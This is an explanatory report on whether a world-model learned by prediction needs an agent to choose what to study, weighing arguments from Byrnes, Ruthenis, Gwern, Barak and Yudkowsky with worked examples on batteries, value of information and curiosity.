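# Whether a world-model learned by prediction needs an agent that chooses what to study and think about

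## The question and the ideas it rests on

Large language models learn most of what they know by guessing missing words in text. Researchers disagree about whether such training could ever be enough for invention, or whether invention also requires something that decides what to investigate. Suppose a system has trained on every paper, patent and laboratory notebook about batteries, and has become very good at guessing how such texts continue. The system may already contain an idea for a better battery that nobody has had, in the sense that the right request would bring it out. Or it may produce no such idea until something sets out to find a better battery and chooses what to read, test and think about for that purpose.

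A modest example is mat2vec, which Tshitoyan and colleagues trained on roughly 3.3 million abstracts of materials-science papers, with no labels and no rules of chemistry, according to the review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026). Training turned each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts got similar lists. *14 Examples of How LLMs Can Transform Materials Science and Chemistry* (2023) explains that such a model can help discover materials by measuring how close the list for a compound such as Li₂CuSb is to the list for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. The model learned entirely by predicting words, but people chose the word "thermoelectric" for the comparison.

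Some people think a good enough model of the world already contains the concepts that new inventions need, or can generate them on request. Others think something must choose what to observe, read, ask and think about, because the possible questions are endless and hard problems take trial and error. In the comments under Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis argued for the first view and Steven Byrnes for the second. Both are AI safety researchers. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet expressing the second view: "Understanding doesn't come from passive content consumption."

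### Learning by prediction

In self-supervised prediction, a system guesses hidden or upcoming parts of its data and corrects itself by comparing its guesses with the actual data. Byrnes (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, gives the example of a film of a falling rock. To predict the picture a few seconds later, the system has to predict that the rock stops at the ground.

Suppose a text model's training data contain the sentence "After a night at minus forty degrees the electrolyte had frozen" (the electrolyte is the substance that carries charge inside a battery). The model receives everything but the last word and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "leaked", 0.3 to "frozen" and 0.2 to "boiled". These figures are invented, and a real model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of candidates. Training reduces the loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model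 gave to the actual word. Here p is 0.3, so the loss is about 1.20, using natural logarithms. If the model had given "frozen" a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6.

Training then corrects the scores that produce these probabilities. To get each probability, the model raises e to the power of that word's score and divides by the total for all the words. Calculus shows that the loss falls fastest when the score of the right word rises in proportion to 1 − p and every other score falls in proportion to that word's own probability. With a step size of one, "frozen" goes up by 0.7, "leaked" down by 0.5 and "boiled" down by 0.2. The probability of "frozen" becomes 0.56 and the loss drops to 0.57. Real training takes far smaller steps, and it changes the network's internal weights rather than the scores directly. The same weights produce the guesses for other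 sentences, so a correction about one frozen electrolyte also changes the model's predictions about other liquids in the cold.

"Prediction" is a slightly loose word for this, because the model guesses at something hidden that need not lie in the future. Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, points out that when GPT-3, an early large language model, was trained to guess the next word, somebody had probably written that word years before. The machinery is also simpler than you might expect from its results. *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026), a University of Edinburgh text, reduces it to conditional probability, weighted averages and learned linear transformations.

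A world-model is the part of a system that represents how things are and what would happen next, separate from the part that decides what to do. *stable-worldmodel-v1*, a short conference paper, describes world-models as compact, predictive representations of an environment's dynamics. A representation of what cold does to liquids would qualify, but a list of memorised sentences would not. The hope behind self-supervised prediction is that, with enough varied data, learning such representations is an easier way to reach a low loss than memorising sentences.

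A forward pass is one run of data through a network's layers. In a language model, it yields one token, which is a word or a piece of one. A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model generates and then takes as input before it answers. A base model is a language model that has been trained by prediction but not yet by reward. Most models in use today have had both kinds of training, so it is hard to attribute their successes to either one.

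### Learning by reward

Children learn to walk by rolling, crawling and wobbling, and keeping what works, rather than by copying adults. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, use this as their example of learning from action, which they contrast with learning from observation. The corresponding method in machines is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the ones that earned reward more likely.

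Prediction and reinforcement learning optimise different quantities. A predictor minimises its average loss over a body of data, and both the data and the rule for what to hide come from outside the system. In reinforcement learning, the world is in a state s at each moment t, and the system takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). It looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of γᵗ·r(s, a), where γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. Its data therefore depend on its own actions. Each example also carries less information, because the system finds out only how well its action turned out, whereas a predictor learns which word was right. LeCun has compared intelligence to a cake on roughly these grounds, with self-supervised learning as the cake and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top.

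Dupoux and colleagues say that learning from action can find truly novel solutions by search, but that it needs a great many attempts and a reward that somebody has to specify well. Learning from observation scales better, but it has no built-in way to decide which data to get next, and it has trouble telling correlation from cause. For example, batteries that run hot may fail early because heat damages them, or because heavy use both heats them and wears them out. Records of ordinary use may never be enough to tell which explanation is right. Heating some lightly used batteries to see what changes would be. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable deliberately instead of watching it vary.

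For this dispute, an agent is a process that chooses between options because of their expected results. Reinforcement learning is one way to make an agent, but a planner that computes the best action from known equations is also an agent, even though it has learned nothing.

### What there is to choose

The options don't have to be bodily movements. There are three things an agent can choose, and arguments about "agency" often switch between them.

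A passive learner takes its data as given, while an active learner selects its data, questions or experiments. Active learners may do better only because they get better data, so psychologists and AI researchers use the yoked comparison, in which a passive learner receives exactly the data that an active learner chose. If the active learner still does better, the act of choosing itself helped it learn.

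An agent can also choose what to think about, even when its data are fixed. A chemist who has finished collecting results can spend the afternoon working out what a thinner separator would do or exploring an analogy with cell membranes, but probably won't have time for both. The standard definition of reinforcement learning, from Sutton and Barto, is learning to map situations to actions to maximise a reward. *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* interprets "actions" to include cognitive ones, such as forming or updating a representation, and under that interpretation a chain of thought is a series of choices.

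Someone must also choose the question. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in March 2025 that breakthroughs need a student who questions what everyone else missed, more than one who can answer everything. In much of automated science, people have not given this choice to the machine. According to *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), the choice of question is either inherited from the human operator or made implicitly inside a prompt. Choosing the data, choosing the question and doing the thinking can be divided between people and a machine. In a proposal from Byrnes's 2019 essay, people fix the training data and their order in advance, lock the finished world-model, and then ask it how someone might design a better solar cell, leaving only the thinking to the machine.

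In this report, chosen attention means selecting what to observe, read or think about. It has little to do with the "attention" inside a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with LeCun, describes the transformer as a stack of associative memory modules that compare inputs with each other. For each token, an attention layer computes how much weight to give the other tokens in the input, but it cannot fetch new text. Chosen attention determines what an agent takes in and what it dwells on. In Byrnes's example, an entomologist and a botanist can look at the same picture of a garden and learn quite different things from it because they care about different things.

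### Four claims that go under one name

"Prediction is not enough" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The boldest objection is that prediction alone cannot yield new concepts, even in principle. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, calls language models structurally incapable of the leap from experience to new axioms, and uses general relativity as his example. When Einstein began, Newton's theory of gravity had almost no error left for a learner to reduce. Experiments had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to one part in a billion, and astronomers had attributed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A learner that changes only when its predictions fail would have had no reason to move towards curved spacetime. Zahavy's remedy is a world-model grounded in simulated sensation, so his objection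 applies to text as training material at least as much as to prediction. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, reports that it often hears a blunter version in debate, which holds that models trained over a probability distribution may manage simple derivations of rules they have seen but will never uncover genuinely new knowledge.

The blunt version is wrong if "new knowledge" includes new facts. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, define a discovery as a true statement that is absent from the training data. The data make some unseen statements much more plausible than others. If all were equally likely to be true, a model would have practically no chance of finding a true one, because the false ones vastly outnumber the rest. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models on materials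 from a November 2024 copy of a public database, then asked for materials that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. The models received the chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal with its composition removed, and they named the exact formula for some of the materials.

The model puts forward falsehoods along with discoveries. If the data give every plausible candidate a chance between α and β of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among the candidates it puts forward lies between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). At even odds, that is one falsehood per discovery. None of this addresses Zahavy's claim, which is about new axioms rather than additional compounds. It also isn't a clean test of prediction alone, because neither model started as a base model and people set every question.

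A more moderate claim is that prediction could get there in principle, but would take too much time and computing to be practical. Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, grants that an ideal predictor, able to search all computable programs on an imaginary machine without limits, could copy a learner that keeps improving, but he denies that real transformers could. If a transformer was shown a game-playing system getting better at the Atari game Breakout over a million updates, and its weights were then frozen, it would have to reproduce with fixed weights what the other system did by changing its own. Byrnes thinks it would fail even with ten thousand forward passes and a chain of thought. His claim is about the growth of a whole new field of knowledge over years, and he accepts that a model can imitate someone who has just studied category theory for a month.

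Another possible view is that an agent that chooses is needed to use a world-model but not to build it. Byrnes's 2021 essay describes a design in which a world-model trained purely by prediction is one "gear" in a larger machine that plans and learns from reward. By then he had come to think that prediction alone would probably not lead to human-level AI. He notes that others disagree, including advocates of "microscope AI", who would examine the inside of a trained model to learn what it knows instead of letting it act.

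The last claim is that a chooser is needed but doesn't have to be part of the AI. It may be a person. In his reply to Byrnes, Ruthenis says that if constructing the right concepts takes agency, the human operator could contribute it. Dupoux and colleagues observe that experts already do much of the choosing, since they collect and curate the data for each stage of training, which Dupoux and colleagues consider a defect. The chooser may also be a fixed rule. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* looks for questions where papers contradict each other, where a result rests on a single source, or where nobody has examined an assumption. An agent presumably wrote that rule, but the rule itself is not an agent because it selects questions without weighing expected results.

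If a base model produced even one new concept, that would refute the claim of impossibility but not the other three claims, at least if a person had written the prompt.

### What counts as a new concept

A new concept here means a reusable idea that is absent from the training data and makes further problems easier to solve. The formula of an unrecorded compound is new, but it isn't reusable and doesn't make other problems easier. The idea of storing lithium ions between the layers of a solid would qualify for a system trained only on data from before that idea, because chemists could apply it to different electrode materials. Absence is easier to check, since the cutoff date of the training data is often enough to establish it. Whether an idea makes other problems easier is a matter of degree and may take years to show.

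It is hardest to judge whether an idea is new when it recombines old ones. Ruthenis gives the example of a triangular lightbulb. Hardly anyone has thought of one, but anyone can on request, and he says that our world-models effectively contain it. He expects inventions to work the same way: pick the needed concepts, plug them into each other in the right way, and run the result. But the triangular lightbulb helps with nothing else, whereas the matrix let mathematicians treat a whole system of equations as a single object. The matrix can also be described as a combination of old parts, a rectangular table of numbers and a rule for multiplying one table by another. So an idea made of old parts can still be new, or almost nothing in mathematics would count as new.

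Other writers draw the line by how the idea came about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has distinguished interpolation, extrapolation and invention, and *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) starts from that division. Zahavy, as reported in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, separates picking the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does with symptoms, from inventing a cause for which language has no template yet. He concedes that language models can do the former. Both schemes require a judgement about the process, and the matrix's origin can be described either way. A test by use avoids that problem. It also shows that the two camps disagree less about whether the parts of the matrix already existed than about what it takes to pick those parts, and that multiplication rule, out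 of all the others.

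## The argument that there are too many things to learn

Ruthenis works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. In September 2025, he proposed in *Research Agenda* to build a world-model with no agent attached. A program would compress a large body of data into a structure that people can read, and people would then find or assemble inventions in it. He wants the model to be good enough to yield, for example, a method for raising adult intelligence. Byrnes objected in the comments that you need to build in agency to get a good world-model, or at least one better than a language model's.

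Byrnes's reason was that there are effectively infinitely many things to find out. He wrote that if he cared about wrinkly shirts, he could learn vastly more about them than any human has ever known. He could look for mathematical theorems in the patterns of the wrinkles, or test whether a sheep's diet affects how badly its wool creases. There are even more possible inventions, because inventions combine things. Suppose a battery has five parts and chemists know a thousand candidates for each. That gives 10¹⁵ designs, and a computer that checked a thousand a second would need more than 30,000 years to finish.

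Byrnes sees only one solution, an agent that wants something. Its wants make some information more valuable to it than other information, and this guides what it studies, notices and thinks about. Byrnes adds that the objection might not apply, or might take a different form, depending on what Ruthenis wants the model for. A model built for one narrow purpose has less to learn than a model of everything.

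### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is how much better one's decisions are expected to be after learning something than before. The engineer Ronald Howard gave the idea its standard form in 1966. Let u(a) be how good the result of option a turns out to be, and let x be what one might learn. Then

value of x = E[ max over a of E(u(a) | x) ] − max over a of E(u(a)),

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is the expected result of choosing after seeing x, and the second is the expected result of choosing now.

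Suppose a battery company can keep its present electrolyte, which is worth 60, or switch to a new one, which has an even chance of working and is worth 100 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The new one is worth 50 on average, so without further information the company keeps the old one. With a perfect test, the company would learn half the time that the new electrolyte works, and would switch and get 100. The other half of the time it would keep the old one and get 60. The average with the test is 80, which is 20 more than without it, so the company should pay up to 20 for the test.

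A fact about shirts is worth 0 to this company, because it would choose the same electrolyte whatever the fact turned out to be. A complete record of how ten thousand shirts creased might run to billions of bits and would still be worth 0, while the perfect test is valuable even though it gives only one bit, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

Information about the right subject can be worthless too. If the test is right only 60% of the time, a good result raises the new electrolyte's expected worth from 50 to 60, which only equals the old one's, so the test is worth nothing. If the test is right 80% of the time, a good result raises the new electrolyte's expected worth to 80. The company then averages 70 instead of 60, so the test is worth 10.

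Part of Byrnes's argument follows from the definition. If a learner has no preference between outcomes, u is the same for every option, so both terms are equal and every piece of information is worth 0. The value of information then gives the learner no reason to study batteries instead of shirts. But the creasing record might be worth a great deal to a shirt manufacturer choosing between two weaves.

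But having a goal doesn't by itself remove the explosion. To apply the formula to every possible question, an agent would have to list endlessly many questions and work out what it would do after each answer. It needs a rough sense of which questions bear on its goal, and it has to get that from what it already knows about the world. The calculation is easier when there are few options. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language-model agents that receive an incomplete request and must decide whether to act on it or interrupt the user with a question.

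### Choosing the training data

Ruthenis gave three replies. The first was that people can control what the model learns by choosing its training data. Instead of training on the Pile, a large public collection of text, they could assemble a dataset about the phenomenon they want to understand.

This excludes the shirts, but any subject has endless pointless questions of its own. A model trained only on batteries could use all its capacity to model the scratches on their casings. Ruthenis's own plan has a similar problem. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, posted three days after the main proposal, describes a step called dataset-assembly, in which the program must work out which variables to consider, and which samples and functions of them.

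One of Ruthenis's examples is the glider, a small pattern that drifts across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, where cells switch on and off under fixed rules. A program that watches one fixed group of cells sees the glider for only a few steps. To learn the concept, it has to take only those steps from that group and then follow the pattern to other cells. That is much easier for a program that already has the concept, and Ruthenis says that learning the concept and choosing the data have to be done jointly. He compares the rules of thumb for assembling datasets to "research taste" in people, which includes knowing what to pay attention to in a new field. He had no proper model of this step when he wrote the post.

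So under the first reply, people choose the subject, and a mechanism that doesn't exist yet makes the finer choices. That mechanism might not have to want anything in the ordinary sense, since it could select the parts of the data that it predicts will reveal a simple pattern. It would be an agent under the definition used here, because it would choose between options based on their expected results, but its only goal would be to find structure. Byrnes could reasonably say that this concedes his point, though Ruthenis could reply that such a mechanism is very different from an agent that cares about batteries.

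This reply is also in some tension with his case for general methods. A commenter on *Part 3* suggested that he spend one to six months trying to solve a particular problem, such as enhancing intelligence through genetics, to find out what knowledge and data it requires. Ruthenis answered that solving the general problem is often easier than attacking a complex field directly, and that people got further in biology by putting biological data into a general-purpose language model than by building models of biology by hand. He allowed that one still has to study the details of the field afterwards. But if these methods are powerful because they are general, using a narrow dataset may lose some of that power.

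### Assembling concepts on demand

His second reply addresses the number of possible inventions. He says that a good enough world-model can store knowledge in its smallest parts and combine them into a specific invention only when somebody needs it, as with the triangular lightbulb.

This solves the storage problem. If a battery has five parts and there are a thousand candidates for each, a model has to store only those 5,000 candidates and some rules for combining them, rather than all 10¹⁵ designs. But Byrnes was asking how anything would find the right design. "Triangular lightbulb" names the parts to combine, whereas "a battery that lasts twice as long" names only the effect, so the model or its user still has to find parts that produce it.

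How hard that is depends on how far the problem can be split into independent parts. If the model can judge each part of the battery by itself, it needs only 5,000 checks. If every part affects every other, it may have to consider a large share of the 10¹⁵ combinations. A real battery is somewhere in between. An electrolyte that works well with one electrode may corrode another, but its price doesn't depend on the colour of the casing. Ruthenis expects most problems to split up well, because he thinks the low-level parts of most systems are independent of each other once you know the system's high-level state, which is why people can think about an economy without tracking every company.

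The right representation can also shrink the search. In reply to a different commenter, Ruthenis pointed out that some geometry problems become complicated systems of nonlinear equations when written in coordinates, but need only a known theorem and a few easy steps if you reason about the figures directly. Counting combinations can therefore make a problem look much harder than it is. But someone or something has to find the right representation, and the model may not yet contain the one needed for a new invention.

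### Letting a person do the wanting

The third reply was that the human operator could supply any agency that is needed, provided that the operator understands the world-model well enough.

The definition of value of information allows this. It requires preferences, but a person can hold them while a machine makes the predictions. In the electrolyte example, a manager could supply the figures 60, 100 and 0, and a model with no goals could supply the odds.

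An operator would struggle to direct all of a machine's study because there are so many choices to make. A person who asks for a better battery has made one choice, but the investigation that follows contains thousands of smaller ones, such as whether to look into the separator first or whether to recheck a surprising result. If there are 10,000 of these and the operator needs a minute for each, the choosing alone takes about 167 hours. If the operator delegates the smaller choices to the machine, the machine is choosing what to think about in order to reach a goal, even though someone else set that goal.

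The operator must also choose what to read. Ruthenis compares understanding the finished model to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. He wants the model to have a clear hierarchy so that people can find specific information quickly. That would help a great deal, but nobody could read the whole model, so the operator's sense of what matters would decide which parts led to inventions.

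This reply also applies only after training, whereas Byrnes's claim was partly about building the model. An operator who arrives after training can use only the concepts that training produced. To cover both stages, Ruthenis needs the first and third replies together, with people choosing the data before training and the questions afterwards. That combination is coherent, but it makes the whole system an agent, with the human as the part that wants something. It would satisfy Byrnes's requirement in a form he may not have intended.

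### Whether curiosity is enough

One possibility between these two positions is that the system needs some way to choose what to study, but a general desire to learn would be enough, without a particular interest in batteries or any other subject.

One way to define that desire is expected information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty:

gain from x = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | x) ],

where θ is whatever one is uncertain about and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For the perfect electrolyte test, the uncertainty falls from one bit to zero, so the gain is one bit. If the odds that a sheep's diet affects wrinkles are also even, an experiment that settles the question gains exactly one bit too. The company values the first at 20 and the second at 0, but a system that follows information gain would be indifferent between them.

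Seeking expected information gain avoids one problem with seeking surprise. A system that sought surprise would watch a fair coin being tossed forever, because it could never predict the next toss. If it instead sought information gain about the coin, it would soon be confident that the coin was fair and would learn almost nothing from further tosses.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, proposed rewarding a system for learning progress, which means improvement in its predictions. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, adopts this as the core objective of both human and artificial agents and writes it roughly as

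reward = L(old model, data) − L(new model, data),

where L is the total of −log p over a stretch of observations. The old and new models are the same system before and after an update, and both face the same observations, which come after the update. When a language model's probability for "frozen" rose from 0.3 to 0.56 in the earlier example, its loss fell from 1.20 to 0.57. If a correction brought the same improvement on the next sentence about liquids in the cold, the reward would be 0.63. A fair coin gives no reward because the loss stays at 0.69 however much the system learns. A lamp that is always on gives none either, once the system predicts it perfectly. The system therefore favours patterns that are neither random nor trivial, and what counts as trivial changes as it learns.

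Such a system probably wouldn't study shirts forever without switching subjects, because progress on any one subject tends to slow down. Suppose it makes progress of 1/k in its kth hour on a subject, and there are a thousand equally learnable subjects. It will switch whenever another subject offers more progress, so after 10,000 hours it will have spent about ten hours on each, including ten on batteries and ten on wrinkled shirts. It won't get stuck, but it will specialise in a useful subject only if that subject happens to be unusually learnable. It might also stay with shirts if it keeps finding new questions about them as fast as it answers the old ones.

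Byrnes has similarly argued elsewhere that a purely curious system might spend eternity running Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells that produces endlessly complicated patterns, or finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, while ignoring people and technology. He thinks a system starting from nothing does need a curiosity drive, and probably also a built-in tendency to attend to certain things, as newborns attend to faces. Once the system is competent and has a goal, such as making a better solar cell, he thinks it can do without the drive, because it will have learned that looking for surprises helps it reach its goals.

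Csaky could answer in two ways. First, a system that tries to predict as far ahead as possible has a reason to prefer general laws to isolated facts. A theory of how thin sheets bend would improve its predictions about shirts, leaves and battery separators at once, and Csaky expects an interest in mathematics and physics to emerge for this reason. Second, a curious agent should want to remove the limits on its learning, whether they lie in its senses, its memory or its ability to act. A curious robot that keeps running out of power would have a reason to want a better battery, even though nobody told it to care about batteries.

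Those answers make curiosity more useful than the shirt example suggests, but they don't guarantee that the system will study what people want it to. The robot has no such reason to study a disease that affects only humans. Csaky also subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and maintaining memory, which helps the system decide when to stop but not which discoveries would be good for anyone. He hypothesizes that learning progress is linked to useful control, but expects exceptions, such as things that are easy to predict and impossible to control.

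The pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that curiosity is needed. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, he argues that systems trained to maximise reward will learn to explore only if exploring increases their reward. Plants are never curious because they can do little with what they might learn, and young animals are more curious than old ones because they have longer to benefit. The title of another essay states the general point, *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. An agent that wants a working electrolyte will run the test because the test is worth 20, whether or not it enjoys finding out.

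Gwern describes a population of robots in which no individual explores out of curiosity. Each robot commits to a single hypothesis about the world and acts on it until the robot succeeds or is destroyed, and a shared model learns from the results. Whatever assigns the hypotheses to the robots still chooses what to try. He adds that machines may not need to explore much, because humans have already left so many records of their experiments and mistakes.

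### Choices inside the machine

In an earlier and better-known essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that learning systems benefit from making choices at every level of their operation, not just about which subjects and questions to pursue. He is arguing against the idea that AI could be safe and just as useful if it only answered questions and left all action to people. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised that idea, used Google Maps as his example of a tool, since it scores possible routes and shows the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it.

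Gwern's catalogue covers choices at five levels.

| Level | What the system can choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One computation | Which parts of the input to process, what to look up in memory, when to stop | Spending longer on an ambiguous part of a picture |
| Training | Which examples to learn from next, how far to adjust the weights | Practising more on examples it gets wrong |
| Dataset | Which new examples to request | Asking for cats after seeing 99 dogs and one cat |
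| Design | The number of layers, the type of unit, the learning rate | One network designing another |
| Environment | Which experiment or move to try | Taking more measurements where the estimates are worst |

He says these choices help mainly because a model learns very little from most data points. A million more examples of a kind it already predicts accurately will barely change it, while one example from a region it has never seen may change it a lot. Human experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so their records seldom show what happens after one, and a model that learns from those records may behave bizarrely as soon as it strays from what the experts usually do. This is also a problem for Ruthenis's first reply, since people who choose the training data can only choose from what somebody recorded.

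Even a little choice can be valuable. Gwern cites a result that if each arriving customer checks two random queues and joins the shorter one, the longest expected delay grows far more slowly with the number of queues than if each customer joins one at random. Checking three or more adds comparatively little.

The catalogue uses the idea of choice quite broadly, though. Gwern includes the attention layers of a neural network because they give some parts of the input more weight than others. But ordinary training by prediction produces those weights, and the network doesn't compare the expected results of attending to different parts. If this counts as agency, then every transformer already has some, and the two camps no longer disagree about whether prediction needs an agent. Only the levels where the system decides which data to request and which experiments to run are relevant to Byrnes's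 objection.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to act as a tool and only answer questions. Its options therefore include all of the tool's options, so its best option is at least as good as the tool's best. For the same reason, free information never has negative value to an ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore it.

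Gwern's conditions are that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a long enough future to make up for what it loses by exploring. These conditions matter more than the word "trivial" suggests. Suppose the electrolyte test costs 25. A company that always tests will average 80 − 25 = 55, which is less than the 60 it would get by never testing. An agent that has learned not to test also gets 60, but it may have paid for several useless tests while learning that. Gwern acknowledges that agents can be harder to build, need much more computing and sometimes need more data, but he claims that they do better in the end and that the gap probably grows as tasks get harder.

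The proof also compares an agent with a tool by itself, while Ruthenis and Karnofsky have in mind a tool together with a person, and that pair can choose experiments too. Gwern expects companies to remove the person, mostly for reasons of speed and cost. He also recognises that someone could accept the proof and still believe the best agent and the best tool are equally intelligent, because "at least as good" allows for a tie.

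### The intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that most of a system's intelligence comes from the part without goals. He explains the idea in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), on his blog Windows on Theory. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke. Barak is much weaker than she is, but he is stronger when he drives a forklift. If strength means what one can do, it belongs to the driver and the forklift together, and the forklift can provide nearly all of it without having any goals.

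He suggests that a language model provides intelligence in the same way. Nearly all the computing used to train one goes into learning to continue a sequence, and people can phrase many problems as sequences to continue. As the model gets better at this, it gets better at solving problems without becoming an agent. An agent can then use its intelligence, whether that agent is a person or an AI made from the same model with a prompt or further training.

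When readers asked him about Gwern's essay, Barak replied that he wasn't denying that agents are useful or that people would build them. But he said that training for prediction on static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, went into this stage, and the rest into what he called a light adapter. AI companies have since moved a much larger share of their computing into reinforcement learning, so his figure describes models of that period.

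Even for GPT-3.5, a part's share of the computing doesn't measure how necessary it is. A forklift driver supplies almost none of the lifting force but still decides which pallet to move. Barak's argument is good evidence against the strongest reading of Byrnes, that a model can't acquire a rich stock of concepts unless it chooses its own data. It leaves open whether anything could use those concepts to invent something new without an agent choosing what to think about. The claim that agents need world models has stronger support. *General Agents Need World Models*, by Richens and colleagues, proved that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

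Static data also reflect people's choices about what to study and write about. People wrote most of the text that language models train on because they wanted to know, sell, win or explain something, and they mostly left out what nobody cared about. A model that trains on this text benefits from their choices without making any itself, which may be why it learns so much more about batteries than about the creases in shirts. Where nobody has cared enough to investigate, as with the sheep's diet, the model can only extrapolate from related facts. Better data will exist only if someone or something decides to run the experiment.

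## The argument that hard thinking is trial and error

Byrnes has another argument for building in agency, which would apply even if people had chosen the training data perfectly. Some answers follow from what a system already knows but take a lot of work to reach, and something has to decide which ideas to pursue and which to drop. He used to think a predictor could do this by itself.

Byrnes's 2019 essay proposed asking a locked world-model for a better solar cell. A commenter raised the harder case of asking a text model for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and argued that it would repeat what people have said about curing the disease. The commenter thought that finding a real cure would take many logical steps, each narrowing the possibilities, and that the design lacked any such search. Byrnes disagreed. He expected that a future predictor, given the words "The proof of this theorem is"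 and some time to think, would search through its mathematical concepts, invent new ones, and eventually output its guess.

He also explained how a predictor might surpass the people it learned from. Suppose a model has to fill in the blank in a paper's report that a treated cell "appeared to be ____" under the microscope. Understanding biology better improves its prediction, even after it has surpassed the best human biologist. You could then ask it about an experiment that nobody has done. The commenter replied that the model would still give the most likely continuation, so if human writing on a topic is unreliable, the model will learn to be unreliable in the same way. Byrnes suggested adding a special label to the fifty most insightful journal articles during training, then adding the same label to the question.

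By 2021, he had lost faith in this plan because he thought that building new knowledge and answering hard questions required reinforcement learning. GPT-3 could give answers that come to mind immediately. For harder questions, a thinker has to break the problem down, brainstorm, and give up on dead ends, and it has to learn when to do each.

Byrnes compared this to winning a video game. Each move affects later moves, so the possibilities multiply. You may get early hints about whether a move was wise, but you don't know until you win. He thought the only reliable way to succeed at either was to keep trying different things and learn which ones work. He wasn't certain of this. Someone had recently tried to persuade him to return to pure prediction, and had mostly left him confused.

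The comparison is good evidence that hard problems require search, but Byrnes had already accepted that in 2019, when he suggested running a search algorithm that people understood over the model's concepts. A search of that kind can already be an agent in the broad sense. His new claim was that the searcher has to learn from its own successes and failures. Games only partly support this. For about twenty years, chess programs with mostly handwritten search and scoring rules outplayed the best humans, until programs that learned from their own games overtook them.

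### A perfect model of a puzzle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had already argued that a good world-model does not find solutions by itself. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he responded to Karnofsky, who had sketched his ideal tool as a short program that predicted the outcome of every possible action, scored each outcome, and showed the user the best action. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that a program for harder problems could not hope to check every option.

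His example was the Rubik's Cube. The rules are simple enough that a computer can predict the result of any sequence of moves without error, so its world-model of the cube is perfect. But the cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and you can't tell by looking at one how few moves would solve it. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer.

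Nobody could have done this by trying moves in their head. People studied the structure of the puzzle and then wrote programs that searched it in a way no brain can. Yudkowsky concluded that to beat humanity's best solutions, a planner would have to be able to do original computer science research and write its own code. He counted four parts of Karnofsky's program that nobody had explained how to build: the world-model, and the parts that would understand what the user wants, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan.

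A reader objected that Google Maps exists and does no computer science research. This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's argument as a reply to Karnofsky, but it matters less for invention, where the aim is to find something people haven't found.

The cube also provides some evidence for the other side. In *Self-Supervision Is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, Kyo Takano scrambled a solved cube with random moves and trained a network to guess the last move. Undoing that move usually brings the cube closer to being solved. Takano's program used these guesses to choose which sequences of moves to explore, and it did better than DeepCubeA, an earlier program trained by reinforcement learning. Takano's program still had to search, but it learned where to search purely by prediction.

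This method relies on knowing what the solved cube looks like. A chemist who wants a battery that lasts twice as long can't start from that battery and work backward, because she doesn't yet know what it is made of.

### How fast the possibilities multiply

Suppose an invention takes eight steps, with ten options at each. That gives 10⁸ paths, or 100 million. If a good guide rules out all but two options at each step, that leaves 2⁸ paths, or 256. A laboratory could test 256 designs in a year or so, but not 100 million.

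Prediction can provide such a guide. A model trained on a lot of chemistry text gives most of its probability to steps chemists would consider sensible, and someone could test only those. But the guide will sometimes rule out the right step. If it keeps the right step 90% of the time, the chance that the correct path is among the 256 paths left is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If it keeps three options at each step and includes the right one 97% of the time, the chance rises to about 78%, but there are now 6,561 paths to check.

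The right step in an invention may look wrong to most chemists. A guide that has learned from their writing will then tend to rule it out, and imitating them more accurately won't help. But a model that predicts the results of experiments, as in Byrnes's example of the treated cell, could still favour that step.

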